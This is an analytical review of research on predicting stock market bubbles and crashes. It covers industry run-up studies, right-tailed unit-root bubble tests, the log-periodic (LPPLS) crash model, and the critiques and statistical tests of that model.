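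The figure of 80 per cent comes from 12 crashes in 15 cases. Assuming independent cases, a sample that small is compatible with a true probability of anywhere from about 55 to 93 per cent. But the cases are not independent, because chemicals, electrical equipment and utilities all qualified in 1929, and several technology industries did so in 1999 and 2000. The researchers allow for this by grouping cases from the same calendar year in their significance tests. The international sample helps less than its size suggests, because many countries went through the same commodity boom in 2007 and 2008.

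The researchers also tested whether steep rises are merely a sign of volatile industries, in which large falls and large gains are both common. Allowing for past volatility weakened the link between rises and crashes only slightly. Further booms were also no more likely after larger rises. After a rise of 50 per cent, 20 per cent of American industries went on to beat the return on cash by at least 40 per cent over two years, compared with 18 per cent after a rise of 100 per cent.

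Niels Gormsen, another finance researcher, independently replicated the results before publication. William Goetzmann had earlier studied national stock markets that doubled within a year and also found that crashes became more likely, but only modestly. Greenwood and colleagues attribute part of the difference to their definition of a crash, which includes falls that start from a much higher price than the one at the warning. Precious metals shares, for example, triggered the warning in December 1979, more than doubled again in nine months and then fell by 48 per cent. That counts as a crash under their definition, yet two years after the warning the shares were still 9 per cent above their price when they triggered it.

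### How long prices kept rising

After the 40 American run-ups, industries returned an average of 7 per cent over one year and zero over two. The two-year average combines industries that crashed, which lost 42 per cent, with the others, which gained 46 per cent. Industries that had risen by 125 per cent or more lagged the market by an average of 14 percentage points over the next two years, but with only 21 cases, that could easily be chance.

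The average delay of six months between the warning and the peak also conceals a wide spread. Of the 21 industries that crashed, nine peaked within three months of the warning, six after five to nine months, and six after 11 to 17 months. Coal shares qualified in June 2008, at their peak, and then fell by 74 per cent. Computer hardware qualified in March 1999 and gained another 113 per cent over 17 months before falling by 68 per cent. (The paper's text gives 107 per cent, for precious metals, as the largest gain before a peak, but the table in the same paper has 108 per cent for precious metals and 113 per cent for hardware.)

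This spread matters most to anyone who is judged after a year. One year after the warning, shares were down by an average of 41 per cent in the nine cases with an early peak, but up by 22 per cent in the other twelve, where selling would have looked like a mistake. After two years the two groups were down by 49 and 37 per cent, so the delay made much less difference.

Some warnings were wrong. Computer software stocks triggered a warning three times. They gained 128 per cent in the two years after the first, in August 1978, and 42 per cent in the two years after the second, in October 1992. Only the third, in March 1999, came before a crash.

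Greenwood and colleagues conclude that peaks are "extremely hard to call", but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for fragility, because they applied one fixed threshold to every industry and did not try to fit a date to any of them. Sornette could reply that the shape of the price curve would have distinguished coal in 2008 from hardware in 1999, and the study cannot settle whether that is true.

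### Which run-ups ended in a crash

The researchers also compared 11 features of the run-ups, measured when each industry first qualified. The table gives averages for several of these features in the American sample. Ranks in the table run from 0 to 100 and compare an industry's shares with all listed shares at the time.

| Feature | Run-ups that crashed | Run-ups that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Total rise over two years | 172% | 141% |
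| Change in volatility rank over the last year | +9 | −3 |
| Turnover rank | 67 | 70 |
| Companies that had issued new shares in the last year | 34% | 22% |
| Price-earnings ratio of the whole market, using ten years of earnings | 25.5 | 19.1 |

Turnover, the fraction of a company's shares that changes hands, was high during steep price rises both in industries that later crashed and in those that did not, so it did not help tell the two groups apart. Volatility was also high in both groups, but it had been increasing only in the industries that later crashed. In the international sample, the level of volatility also helped distinguish the groups, while share issuance was a weaker sign than in the United States.

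Crashes were also more likely when the newest companies in an industry had risen fastest. In the American figures, companies in the industries that crashed were older on average, although Greenwood and his co-authors write that they were younger. Only the international figures support their statement.

The researchers measured acceleration by subtracting the first year's return from the two-year return. If a price goes from 100 to 150 and then to 270, its acceleration is 170 − 50, or 120 percentage points. This measure is much cruder than the LPPLS curve. A price that doubles over two years at a steady 41 per cent a year also scores 59, so a positive score does not by itself show that growth is speeding up.

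On the paper's averages, American industries that crashed had gained about 49 per cent in the first year and 82 per cent in the second, while the others had gained 51 and 60 per cent. Because the first-year gains were so similar, the difference in acceleration between the two groups (32 points) is almost the same as the difference in the total rise (31 points), so the American data cannot show whether acceleration matters apart from the size of the rise. The international data are better evidence that it does. Sectors that crashed had gained less than the others in the first year, 45 per cent against 73 per cent, and far more in the second, 133 per cent against 65 per cent.

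With 11 features and 40 cases, one or two features could look useful by chance. After a strict correction for multiple testing, only acceleration significantly separated the American crashes from the other run-ups, and only at the 10 per cent level. Rising volatility and the outperformance of newer companies also passed a one-sided version of the test, which assumes the direction of each effect in advance. Six features passed under a more lenient method that allows a false discovery rate of 10 per cent. In the United States, acceleration predicted crashes better than it predicted returns, although it predicted both abroad.

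### Testing for explosive growth

Econometricians have approached the same problem without choosing a threshold such as a doubling in price. In *Testing for Multiple Bubbles 1*, Phillips, Shi and Yu (2013) test whether a series is growing in a way that random movements would rarely produce. They apply the test to the ratio of the S&P 500's price to its dividends, because the ratio stays the same when price and dividends rise in proportion.

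The test starts from a regression of each month's change in the ratio on its level in the month before:

Δy_t = α + β y_(t−1) + ψ_1 Δy_(t−1) + … + ψ_k Δy_(t−k) + ε_t

Here y_t is the ratio in month t, Δy_t is its change since the previous month, α is a constant and ε_t is random noise. The ψ terms allow for changes that carry over from one month to the next. An equation that explains a series by its own past values is called an autoregression.

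If β is negative, a high ratio tends to fall back. If β is zero, the ratio moves at random and its level doesn't help predict the next change, which econometricians call a unit root. If β is positive, a high ratio tends to rise further, which is called explosive growth in this method. For example, with β at 0.02, and ignoring the constant and the carry-over terms, a ratio of 50 rises by 1 in the next month and a ratio of 100 rises by 2.

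To judge whether β is really positive, the analyst divides the estimate by its standard error, which gives the augmented Dickey-Fuller (ADF) statistic. Economists usually look for large negative values as evidence that a series returns to its average, but Phillips and his co-authors look for large positive ones, in a right-tailed test.

A single regression over 140 years would probably miss a three-year bubble, especially because the collapse afterwards makes the series appear to return to its average. An earlier method, by Phillips, Wu and Yu, addressed this by repeating the regression from a fixed start date, adding one month of data each time. That works well for one bubble, but every later window still includes the first boom and bust, which can hide the next boom. Phillips and colleagues therefore vary the start date too. For each month, they run the regression on every window that ends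 in that month and is longer than a set minimum, and they keep the largest statistic.

Keeping the largest of many statistics raises the chance of a false alarm. If 20 independent windows each had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 64 per cent. Real windows overlap, so the problem is smaller, but the usual critical values would still be too low. The analyst therefore simulates many random series without bubbles, runs the whole procedure on each, and finds the critical value that the largest statistic exceeds only 5 per cent of the time.

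Under the dating rule, a bubble starts in the first month when the statistic rises above its critical value and ends in the first later month when it drops back below. The statistic must stay above that value for a minimum period, so brief blips don't count.

In data from 1871 to 2010, this procedure picked out the boom before the 1929 crash, the post-war boom in 1954, the period around October 1987 and the dot-com bubble. It also picked out two collapses, the banking panic of 1907 and the stock market crash of 1974, because a steep fall can also push the statistic above its critical value. Analysts therefore need to check the direction of prices before calling an alarm a bubble. The earlier method found only two episodes in the same data and missed the subprime crisis, so the number of bubbles detected depends partly on how the analyst arranges the windows.

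Even a correct finding of explosive growth does not prove that there is a bubble. Phillips and his co-authors acknowledge that a changing discount rate, the rate at which investors mark down future income, can make prices temporarily explosive. *Comparing the Supremum Augmented Dickey Fuller and Log Periodic Power Law Frameworks* (2019) confirms that the standard test also signals too many bubbles when successive price changes are correlated, and that computing critical values by resampling the data helps. Many LPPLS users accept a fit after running an ordinary ADF test on its errors, but Grobys shows in *Log-periodicity* that the usual critical values let through too many fits to artificial series that contain no LPPLS pattern.

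### Why the alarm comes late and gives no end date

Phillips and colleagues call their method "anticipative" because it can alert a central bank while prices are still rising, but it can do so only after the bubble has stood out from ordinary noise for some time. Suppose a bubble adds 2 per cent a month to a ratio that also moves randomly by about 4 per cent a month. After n months the bubble has added 2n per cent, while the random movements have accumulated to about 4√n per cent, so the bubble's contribution is twice the noise after 16 months. A bubble that added 4 per cent a month would stand out as clearly after four months, and one that added 1 per cent would take 64.

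This is simpler than the real test, but in both, a lower critical value would shorten the delay and produce more false alarms. According to *Asymptotic Behavior of Delay Times of Bubble Monitoring Tests* (2021), a test that uses cumulative sums tends to detect a bubble sooner than an ADF test if the bubble emerges early in the monitoring period.

The rule also dates the end of a bubble late, for a similar reason. In the month after a peak, the windows still contain the whole rise, so the largest statistic is likely to remain high. The ratio has to weaken enough to bring the statistic below the critical value, and by then the market may have been falling for some time. The companion paper, *Testing for Multiple Bubbles* (Phillips, Shi and Yu, 2015), works out how the rule behaves in very large samples and describes it as consistent. This means that, for changes that have already happened,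 the estimated start and end dates approach the true ones as observations accumulate.

Whitehouse, Harvey and Leybourne have tried to reduce the delay in detecting a bubble's end. Their procedure monitors for a bubble and, once it has found one, checks whether the average price change has switched from positive to negative. It detects the onset of a crash as new data arrive, but only after prices have started to fall.

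An analyst also cannot forecast when the bubble will end by running the regression forward. With β fixed at 0.02, the ratio grows by about 2 per cent a month and doubles every 35 months indefinitely, so there is no date at which the equation breaks down.

The same is true if y is the logarithm of the price, although a positive β then means that the price's percentage growth rate keeps increasing. The price grows faster than exponentially but remains finite on every future date. An analyst who finds that prices are accelerating therefore still has to show that they follow the LPPLS formula and not one with milder acceleration.

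### Reading t_c as the start of a fragile period

Gustavsson, Levén and Sjögren (2016) used the LPPLS model itself to support something close to the view that fragility can be detected but not dated. In *The timing of the popping*, they fitted the model to a selection of historical bubbles. They objected that earlier studies had presented only successful predictions, and set out to show the model's limitations as well.

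Their results partly supported Sornette. Prices during the bubbles seemed to oscillate around a faster-than-exponential rise, and in most cases the estimated end dates were accurate. But the dates depended heavily on when the researchers made the estimate. A forecaster at the time might estimate in March that a bubble will end in June, then in June that it will end in September, without knowing which estimate to trust. Historical tests can make this flaw look minor, because one of the estimates will usually be close to the known peak.

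The problem persisted in a milder form when the same three researchers later examined one mature and two emerging markets. In *Forecasting Bubble Bursts Assessing the Ex-ante Usability of the Log-Periodic Power Law*, Sjögren, Levén and Gustavsson (2020) describe the predicted dates as "somewhat dependent" on the time of the prediction.

Gustavsson and colleagues also concluded that outside events help determine when a bubble ends. They therefore suggested reading t_c as the start of a period when prices are especially sensitive to news. Bad news during that period would burst the bubble, so the model would forecast the market's fragility but not the date of the crash, which would depend on events that can't be predicted from prices.

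This reading is plausible, but it reverses the meaning of t_c. In the theory of Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette, the danger builds before t_c and a crash cannot come after it. Under the new reading, the greatest danger begins at t_c. A crash two months after the estimated date would therefore contradict the original theory but support the new reading. The 1929 crash came several months before the fitted date of March 1930. The original theory allows this, but under the new reading the market crashed before its sensitive period began.

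The reinterpretation also needs a limit on how long the sensitive period lasts. Bad news always arrives eventually, so without a limit almost any later fall would count as a success. A fair test would fix the length of the period in advance and define bad news without looking at how prices responded. It would then compare the market's reaction to similar news before and after t_c. If the reaction was no stronger afterwards, t_c would have given investors no information about fragility either.

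## The case that prices give no usable warning

Fama thinks that people should speak of a bubble only if they can predict its end, and that nobody has shown they can. His objection applies to warnings that a market is fragile as well as to forecasts of a crash date. Other sceptics believe bubbles exist but doubt that anyone can identify one in time, or that a crash would still happen on the predicted date once traders knew it.

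### Fama's demand for a predictable decline

In his Nobel lecture, *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing* (2013), Fama defines a bubble as involving a predictable decline in prices. The expected return just before such a decline must be negative, so anyone who has identified a bubble should be able to make a statistically reliable forecast of a negative return. Fama cites two of his own studies, which tried to predict American market returns from dividend yields and from short-term interest rates, and neither produced such a forecast. Predictions from dividend yields never fell more than two standard errors below zero, the usual threshold for ruling out chance.

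He is also unimpressed by early warnings. Greenwood and colleagues recount his point that Shiller drew attention to high American share prices in December 1996, and that prices then doubled before they fell.

In *Fama on bubbles*, Engsted (2014) disputes both Fama's evidence and his logic. On the evidence, he cites a 2001 study by Campbell and Shiller in which high valuations predicted negative real returns over the following ten years. This contradicts Fama's position on expected returns, though a ten-year forecast does not help date a crash.

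Engsted argues that Fama ignores rational bubbles, in which investors knowingly pay more than an asset's income justifies because they expect to sell it for still more. If such a bubble has a 2 per cent chance of bursting each month and investors require a return of 0.5 per cent a month, it must grow by about 2.6 per cent in every month it survives. It has a 70 per cent chance of bursting within five years, but its expected return is always 0.5 per cent, so Fama's test would never find it.

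Engsted also offers evidence that such bubbles exist. He regressed the price-dividend ratio of American shares on its value a month earlier, using monthly data from 1881 to April 2000, and obtained a coefficient of 1.008 with a standard error of 0.003. A coefficient above 1 indicates explosive growth. But the result depends on the dot-com boom, since earlier studies without data from the 1990s found no explosive growth.

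Engsted's reply shows that bubbles can exist without predictable declines. But investors in its example get no warning, because the bubble is equally likely to burst in any month.

### Why a known date would move

Fama also has a reason to expect the search for predictable declines to fail. WNIN reports his view that if prices were clearly too high, investors would stop buying and the bubble could not get out of control. *Bubbles and Market Crashes* describes a stricter version of this argument. If every trader knows that a market will crash on Friday, they will all try to sell on Thursday, so the price will fall on Thursday instead. Knowing that, they will sell on Wednesday, and so on back to the present, which means the bubble could never have formed.

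The argument depends on the crash being certain. Johansen and colleagues reply that in their model it is only probable, and that the rising price compensates holders for the risk. This reply is sound, but it limits what a forecaster can publish.

Let q be the chance of a crash within a published window and κ, as before, the fraction of the price that a crash would destroy. If H is now the hazard rate added up over the window alone, 1 − q equals exp(−H) and the log price rises by κH without a crash, so holders need a proportional rise of

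(1 − q)^(−κ) − 1

For a crash that would take 30 per cent off the price, the formula gives these figures:

| Chance of a crash within the window | Rise that holders need if no crash comes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3% |
| 25% | 9% |
| 50% | 23% |
| 80% | 62% |
| 95% | 146% |

For a given chance of a crash, the formula requires the same total growth whatever the length of the window, so growth must be faster in a shorter window. An even chance of a crash within two years requires growth of about 0.9 per cent a month, while the same chance within two months requires 11 per cent a month.

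In a market gaining 4 per cent a month, holders earn enough to cover a 23 per cent chance of a crash over two months. If they believed a forecast of an 80 per cent chance, they would sell at once. The reply is therefore consistent with a published window that carries a moderate risk of a crash, or a high risk if prices are already soaring, but not with a forecast of a near-certain crash in an ordinary bull market. It is also consistent with a published t_c, because holders who reach that date without a crash lose nothing when growth stops.

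Even when the theory permits forecasting a window for the crash, investors should not be able to profit from it. In *More on A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes* (2001), Feigenbaum, by then a critic of the theory, compares searching for a profitable strategy within the model to searching for a perpetual motion machine. Reliable profits from the dates would be evidence against the theory that investors are rationally paid for bearing risk. A regulator could still use the dates to judge when the market was most dangerous.

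Feigenbaum also objects that the model contains only one rational trader. Its defenders treat that trader as representing many, but he calls this circular because it assumes that many rational traders could coexist with the bubble.

Other models drop the assumption that everyone knows the date. In one by Abreu and Brunnermeier, which Engsted summarises, rational investors hold shares they believe are overvalued and risk getting out too late. Many hedge funds behaved this way in the late 1990s. *Diagnostics of Rational Expectation Financial Bubbles with Stochastic Mean-Reverting Termination Times* makes t_c random, so each trader chooses an exit date from her own beliefs. *Optimal Bubble Riding* (2022) also has a random bursting time, and its traders enter at different times. These models explain more convincingly why people stay in a bubble, but they are harder to reconcile with a public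 forecast. If traders stay because they disagree about when the bubble will end, a date they all trusted could make them leave together.

Sornette and Johansen (2001), in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, acknowledge that crash forecasts are hard to validate, partly because investors may act on them. If nobody believes a correct forecast, the crash happens and critics call the forecast luck. If everybody believes it, their panic may cause the crash. If enough people believe it to sell early, the bubble may deflate and the forecast will look wrong.

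A forecaster could excuse any failed forecast by claiming that people sold because of it. To make that claim fairly, the forecaster would need evidence that people had read the forecast and acted on it. Sealing the forecast until the outcome is known avoids this problem, but then it cannot serve as a warning.

### Bubbles and changing fundamentals

To call a price too high, an analyst needs to know what it ought to be. Greenspan (2002), in *Economic volatility*, a speech he gave as chairman of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, shows how little the assumptions have to change. For a company whose earnings grow steadily,

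k × (E/P) = r + b − g

Here k is the share of earnings paid out, E/P is earnings divided by price, r is the riskless interest rate, b is the extra return that shareholders demand and g is the growth rate of earnings. If k is 0.6, r + b − g is 4 per cent at a price of 15 times earnings and 2 per cent at 30 times. The American market rose from the first valuation to the second between 1995 and 2000. Either a permanent rise of two percentage points in expected growth or an equal fall in the extra return shareholders demanded would have justified the change, but nobody can observe either one directly.

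Gürkaynak (2008), in *Econometric Tests of Asset Price Bubbles*, concludes that for each paper that finds a bubble, another fits the data equally well without one. For example, Kenneth West's test found a bubble in American shares when he assumed a constant discount rate, but one version of the test no longer found one when he let the rate vary. Froot and Obstfeld found that prices responded to dividends in a way consistent with a bubble, but Driffill and Sola then fit the data about as well by letting dividend growth switch between two regimes.

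Tests can also miss bubbles that exist. Diba and Grossman checked whether prices showed instability that dividends did not, and found none. George Evans then simulated bubbles that periodically collapse to a small value and grow again. Even when a large bubble had a 95 per cent chance of surviving each period, the test missed it more than half the time.

Gürkaynak's survey covers only rational bubbles, so it does not rule out finding irrational ones. But a changing discount rate can cause even the later tests by Phillips, Shi and Yu to give wrong results.

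Sornette and colleagues agree that standard econometrics has not solved the problem. They define a bubble as faster-than-exponential growth, which requires no estimate of fundamental value. But under Greenspan's formula, fundamentals can produce such growth too. If r + b − g falls by half a point a year, from 4 per cent to 2 per cent, the price-earnings ratio rises from 15 to 17.1, 20, 24 and 30, with yearly gains of 14, 17, 20 and 25 per cent. This acceleration has to stop because r + b − g cannot fall to zero, so a forecast of a change of regime might still succeed. But a crash need not follow, because the price can stay at 30 times earnings if the new conditions last.

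Greenspan, unlike Fama, was sure there had been a bubble. He said the Federal Reserve had suspected one, but that it was "very difficult to definitively identify a bubble until after the fact". The following month, Gongloff (2002) reported a private research firm's claim that Greenspan had recognised the bubble in the late 1990s and considered acting against it. The two accounts conflict less if he was fairly confident at the time but not certain.

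He wanted near-certainty because he thought only a rise in interest rates sharp enough to cause a substantial economic contraction would stop a bubble. The Federal Reserve had raised rates by three percentage points or more in 1988–89 and again in 1994–95, and share prices rose after both increases. Those episodes support his doubts about policy but do not show that bubbles are undetectable.

He also argued that if a central bank could reliably measure bubbles, private investors could too, and bubbles would rarely develop. But investors who recognise a bubble may prefer to stay invested while it grows, as hedge funds did in the late 1990s.

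### When outside events set the date

A market may be fragile for a long time before outside news triggers a crash, and prices cannot be used to predict when that news will arrive. In *Remarks on reply to Johansen's comment*, Johansen accepts that outside events triggered some crashes, naming the oil embargo of 1973 and President Nixon's resignation in 1974.

Sornette's group treats the news as secondary in crashes that follow bubbles. *The Nasdaq crash of April 2000* argues that the technology bubble would have collapsed even without the antitrust case against Microsoft. It also describes the market in August 1998 as ripe for a correction when the Russian rouble was devalued. This view is plausible but hard to test, since nobody can rerun 1998 without the devaluation.

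Suppose, as a rough illustration, that seriously bad news arrives every four months on average. A sturdy market that crashes on one such shock in ten has a crash risk of about 2.5 per cent a month. A fragile market that crashes on half of them has a risk of 12.5 per cent a month, but still has a 47 per cent chance of lasting another six months. Even someone who knew exactly how fragile the market was could not date the crash. Dating becomes possible only if the market grows so sensitive that ordinary daily news can set off a crash, as the theory of critical points predicts near t_c.

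The timing of a crash may also be unpredictable when its cause is internal to the market. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) describes a model by Bouchaud and Farmer in which the chance of an event depends on how likely traders believe it to be. Average belief appears to settle, but sudden reversals keep occurring at a rate proportional to λ exp(−A/λ), where λ is how quickly traders discount the past and A is a constant. If A is 1, halving λ from 0.2 to 0.1 makes reversals about 300 times rarer. The rate does not depend on how long the calm has lasted, so feedback can cause a crisis whose timing cannot be predicted from the length of the calm before it.

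### Early doubts among physicists

In *Critical Crashes?*, Ilinski doubted that imitation between traders was the main cause of crashes. Speculators think in minutes and fund managers in years, so he found it hard to believe that they watch one another for years before a crash. He thought they were more likely to act together because they read the same news. Johansen and colleagues replied that traders get little advantage from news that everyone has and value what trusted colleagues tell them. Both accounts explain how traders might sell together, but shared news alone doesn't explain why the risk of a crash would build towards the critical time, t_c.

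Ilinski also argued that investors' attitude to risk changes during a bubble, which matters because the model estimates crash risk from price growth. In the earlier example, a crash risk of 10 per cent a month went with a rise of a little over 3 per cent. If one percentage point of that rise compensates investors for interest and ordinary volatility, the implied risk is only about 7 per cent. Sornette and Johansen extended the model to include such compensation and concluded that it distorts the oscillations without removing them. A forecaster still has to separate this compensation from the part of the rise that reflects crash risk.

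Ilinski calculated that investors who followed some published signals would have sold months too late, at losses of up to 50 per cent. He also found no convincing oscillations in Russian or other emerging markets, but Johansen and colleagues reported a good fit to the Russian bubble that collapsed in 1997–98.

Jean-Philippe Bouchaud, a co-author of the 1996 paper that introduced the theory, soon became one of its critics. *Are Financial Crashes Predictable?*, which he published in 1999 with Laloux, Potters and others, argued that there had been too few crashes to test a formula with seven parameters. Supporters pointed to an options bet on the market fall of October 1997 that had paid five to one. The critics answered that if the options were fairly priced, this payoff implied about a 20 per cent chance of such a fall, so one successful bet was weak evidence for the theory.

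They also disclosed a failed forecast. In 1995, after a log-periodic analysis predicted a crash in Japanese government bonds, one of them bought $1 million of put options, which gain value when a price falls. The crash did not come, and they said that only delicate trading had avoided a loss.

Johansen, in *Comment on "Are financial crashes predictable?"*, replied that he had made the forecast and that it was for about 19 August, not the end of May as Laloux, Potters and colleagues had written. Bond prices peaked on 16 August and fell by 15 per cent over the next 35 trading days. In *Reply to Johansen's comment*, Laloux and colleagues conceded the date but did not accept a slow decline as a crash. The forecast missed the peak by three days, which is impressive for a change of regime, but the options were a bet on a crash. The forecast was private, so outsiders could not check which event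 it had specified.

The critics' other test used the S&P 500 from 1994 to 1997. They found four major troughs, separated by 403, 182 and 97 days. Each gap was about half the one before, which suggested another trough after about 48 days. One came after 44 days, in October 1997. The next was due about 20 days later but never came. If the gaps had kept shrinking at the same rate, the troughs would have converged about 40 days after the October fall, so by this pattern that fall was not the critical time.

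Johansen objected that picking troughs by eye invites bias, and said his group used a consistent fitting procedure. Laloux and colleagues thought an effect this striking should be visible without a fitting procedure.

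## Is the accelerating pattern in the prices or in the fitting?

A fitting procedure avoids the bias of picking troughs by eye, but it can find a convincing LPPLS curve in prices that contain no such pattern. Share prices behave much like a random walk, in which each day's price is the previous day's plus a mostly unpredictable change. These changes accumulate, so the price can move far from its trend and take months to return. Daily changes of about 1 per cent typically add up to a move of about 20 per cent over 400 days. A year or two of prices will therefore often contain two or three large waves even if traders never imitate one another, and a curve with seven adjustable parameters can fit those waves.

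Researchers also choose where the data start. Brée and Joseph (2013), in *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model*, checked the start dates that Johansen and Sornette had used for eight bubbles in Hong Kong's Hang Seng index. The rule was to start at the lowest price before the rise, but in four cases the data started later, by between two months and just over three years. Brée and Joseph could see a reason for two of the later starts, since prices had been flat for years before one bubble and had formed two smaller bubbles before the other. They found no clear reason for the remaining two.

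### Why so many dates fit

The end date, t_c, is especially hard to estimate. The table shows three LPPLS curves, without oscillations, for a price that rises from 100 to 150 in 240 days. The curves differ in the exponent m and in how long after day 240 they reach t_c.

| Day | t_c 30 days later, m = 0.61 | t_c 60 days later, m = 0.50 | t_c 120 days later, m = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
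| 60 | 108.1 | 108.1 | 108.0 |
| 120 | 118.0 | 118.0 | 118.0 |
| 180 | 130.8 | 130.9 | 131.1 |
| 210 | 139.1 | 139.3 | 139.6 |
| 240 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 150.0 |
| At t_c | 173 | 208 | 424 |

Up to day 240, the curves never differ by much more than half a point, which is less than the index might move in an ordinary day. Nobody could choose between them from the prices, although their end dates are up to three months apart. Matching the waves in the curve to the waves in the prices may not rule out many of these dates either, because when a change in t_c shifts the curve's waves, changing the phase φ or the frequency ω can move them most of the way back.

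Estimates of t_c also tend to land soon after the last price in the data. The formula gives no real number after t_c, so the analyst must require t_c to be later than the last price. If an earlier date would have fitted better, the search stops at the first permitted date. Many searches also begin near that date. In a test on Hong Kong prices, Sornette and Johansen started theirs between a week and about ten weeks after the last price. Each new month of data moves the first permitted date forward by a month, so the estimated end can stay just ahead of the present for years.

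In six of Brée and Joseph's best fits to 11 Hong Kong bubbles, t_c came within four days of the last price. These estimates look very accurate because the data ended at each bubble's peak. A method that always put t_c just after the last price would have looked just as accurate.

### The last year before the 1987 crash

Feigenbaum accepted in *A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes* (2001) that the S&P 500 had oscillated before the 1987 crash, but asked whether the oscillations could have arisen by chance. He tested the daily changes in the log of the index instead of its level, which removes most of the random movement that accumulates in the level. If the LPPLS curve describes the expected price, as the theory of Johansen and colleagues requires, its slope describes the expected daily change, so the changes should oscillate too.

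Feigenbaum used prices from January 1980 to September 1987 and an extended formula with nine parameters. Over the whole period, the oscillating part was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The smooth acceleration was not, since chance alone had about a 30 per cent probability of producing it. When he removed the last year before the crash, the oscillating part was no longer significant either, and the best fit gave a critical time of June 1986, 16 months too early. (He places that date shortly after the end of the shortened data, but his later note describes those data as covering 1980 to 1986, so one of the dates must be loose.)

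The formula also fitted the prices before a dip of less than 1 per cent in 1985. Feigenbaum took this as a sign that the pattern might have nothing to do with crashes.

Sornette and Johansen replied that he had thrown away the 15 per cent of the data closest to the critical point, where a power law is easiest to measure. They said their own forecasts had used data ending within a few months of t_c. They would have rejected the 1985 fit because its exponent was 3.53, outside the range of 0 to 1, and the shortened fit because one of its time constants was 1,285 years. They acknowledged that they had not published a precise forecasting method, and said they were "obviously not going to divulge our technique".

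The reply is a fair defence of the theory, but it creates a problem for forecasting. A forecaster who can trust the fit only within a few months of t_c needs to know roughly when t_c is before using the method to find it. Sornette and Johansen also describe the patterns as developing "years in advance", but Feigenbaum's result leaves little statistical evidence for them in the earlier years. In his response, he pointed out that 1980 to 1986 covers most of the period in which the index was supposedly oscillating towards the crash.

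### Tests against random prices

Sornette and Johansen had better evidence from comparisons with other data. In one test, they and their colleagues fitted the formula to 50 randomly chosen 400-week stretches of the Dow Jones index between 1910 and 1996. Eleven fits were about as close as those for the 1929 and 1987 crashes, and six of the 11 also had similar parameters. All six came from the periods before the crashes of 1929, 1962 and 1987. The 1962 result is the most impressive, because the researchers had taken the acceptable parameters from 1929 and 1987 and said they had not previously known about the slow fall of 1962.

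They also simulated 1,000 series with a GARCH model, a standard model of markets in which large price changes tend to follow other large changes but their direction is random. Only two produced an acceptable fit. Feigenbaum objected that such a test rules out only one kind of random process. Sornette and Johansen answered that science always proceeds by rejecting one alternative at a time. They are right, but rejecting the GARCH model is informative only to the extent that it was a plausible explanation for the pattern.

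In 2006, Chang and Feigenbaum ran a Bayesian test, which compares models by how probable each makes the observed data. According to Brée and Joseph, the test used the LPPLS formula, with random noise and a steady upward drift added, to predict each day's change in the S&P 500 before the 1987 crash. The formula did no better than a random walk.

The model had difficulty passing this test because the test required any gap between the price and the curve to persist. Chang and Feigenbaum used the curve to predict only the change in price, so if the price is 5 per cent above the curve today, it should rise by as much as the curve does and the gap should remain. Using the curve to predict the price level would instead mean that the whole gap should vanish overnight, and real gaps may do neither.

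Lin, Ren and Sornette proposed a version of the model in which the residuals, the gaps between the data and the fitted curve, gradually revert towards zero. They tested it on GARCH simulations. According to Grobys, they fitted the curve in moving windows, kept fits whose parameters fell within the usual limits, and checked whether the residuals reverted. Only about 0.2 per cent of the samples passed both tests.

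An early version of the work also claimed few false alarms on real prices, because all five bubbles it identified in the S&P 500 between 1950 and 2008 came before "well-known" crashes. Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010), in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, tested this claim using a fixed definition of a crash, a fall of more than 15 per cent within 12 weeks. By that definition, there were 12 crashes in the period. The model identified bubbles before only two of them, in 1987 and 1998, so it missed ten crashes and its other three warnings were false alarms.

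### Eleven crashes in Hong Kong

Brée and Joseph applied a fixed definition of a crash to the Hang Seng index from 1970 to 2008. A crash began at a peak if that was the highest price in about a year and the index then fell by at least 25 per cent within 60 weekdays. Eleven crashes met this definition, including the eight that Johansen and Sornette had studied. Johansen had suggested that m should lie between 0.15 and 0.51 and ω between 4.8 and 7.9 before a crash. The best fits were within these ranges for seven of the 11 crashes.

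Johansen had derived the limits from earlier bubbles, so the three crashes that he and Sornette had not studied are a better test. The best fits for 1981 and 2000 were well outside the limits. The fit for 2007 was inside them and gave the correct date, which Brée and Joseph count as a partial success. But the data ended at the peak on 30 October 2007 and t_c was one day later, so this may be another case of fits placing t_c just after the last price.

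The limits can also change the forecast. For the bubble that ended in March 2000, the best fit put t_c 290 days after the last price, with ω at 18.35. A fit within the limits put it nine days after, with a typical error less than 5 per cent larger. An analyst who applied the limits would have warned of an imminent crash, while one who took the best fit would have expected the boom to last most of another year. In 1980 the corresponding estimates were three days and 52 days.

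Stricter conditions do not necessarily help. Brée and Joseph cite a study by Graf von Bothmer and Meister, who required that the fitted curve never slope downward and that ω lie between 7 and 13. They applied these conditions to three-year windows of the Dow from 1912 to 2000. A crash followed within a year in 229 of the windows, but the conditions gave a warning in only 65 of those.

Sornette and colleagues accept that Brée and Joseph chose start dates more consistently than the early papers did, and no longer rely on a single start date themselves.

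### How precisely prices can determine t_c

Brée, Challet and Peirano call the LPPLS model "sloppy", meaning that some combinations of its parameters can change a great deal without affecting the fit. They examined the 834 days before the 1987 crash in Hong Kong and found that the squared error was at least a billion times more sensitive to some combinations than to others. The critical time, t_c, was among the parameters with the least effect on the error. That ratio partly reflects the choice of units, since it compares a change of one day in t_c with a change of one unit in the exponent m.

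Their simulation gives a more useful measure. They generated 1,000 artificial series from the formula, with noise like that in the Hong Kong data, and estimated t_c as each series grew longer. The average estimate was correct from about 60 trading days before the end. But a forecaster has only one series, and the standard deviation of a single estimate was about half the time remaining.

With 60 days left, the standard deviation would be 30 days. A window with an 80 per cent chance of containing t_c would run from about 22 to 98 days ahead, and a 95 per cent window from tomorrow to almost four months ahead. The paper gives an 80 per cent window only half as wide, but with normally distributed errors that window would contain t_c only about half the time. These figures assume that prices follow the formula. Brée and colleagues therefore think the windows published by Sornette's group were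 probably too narrow.

In the test by Sornette and colleagues, the standard deviation with 60 days left was about 20 days. One likely reason for the difference is that they drew the noise afresh for each day, so errors soon cancelled out. Brée and colleagues used noise in which 94 per cent of each day's error carried over to the next, which is closer to how real prices depart from a fitted curve. With errors that persistent, 240 days of prices are only about as useful for estimating an average as seven independent observations.

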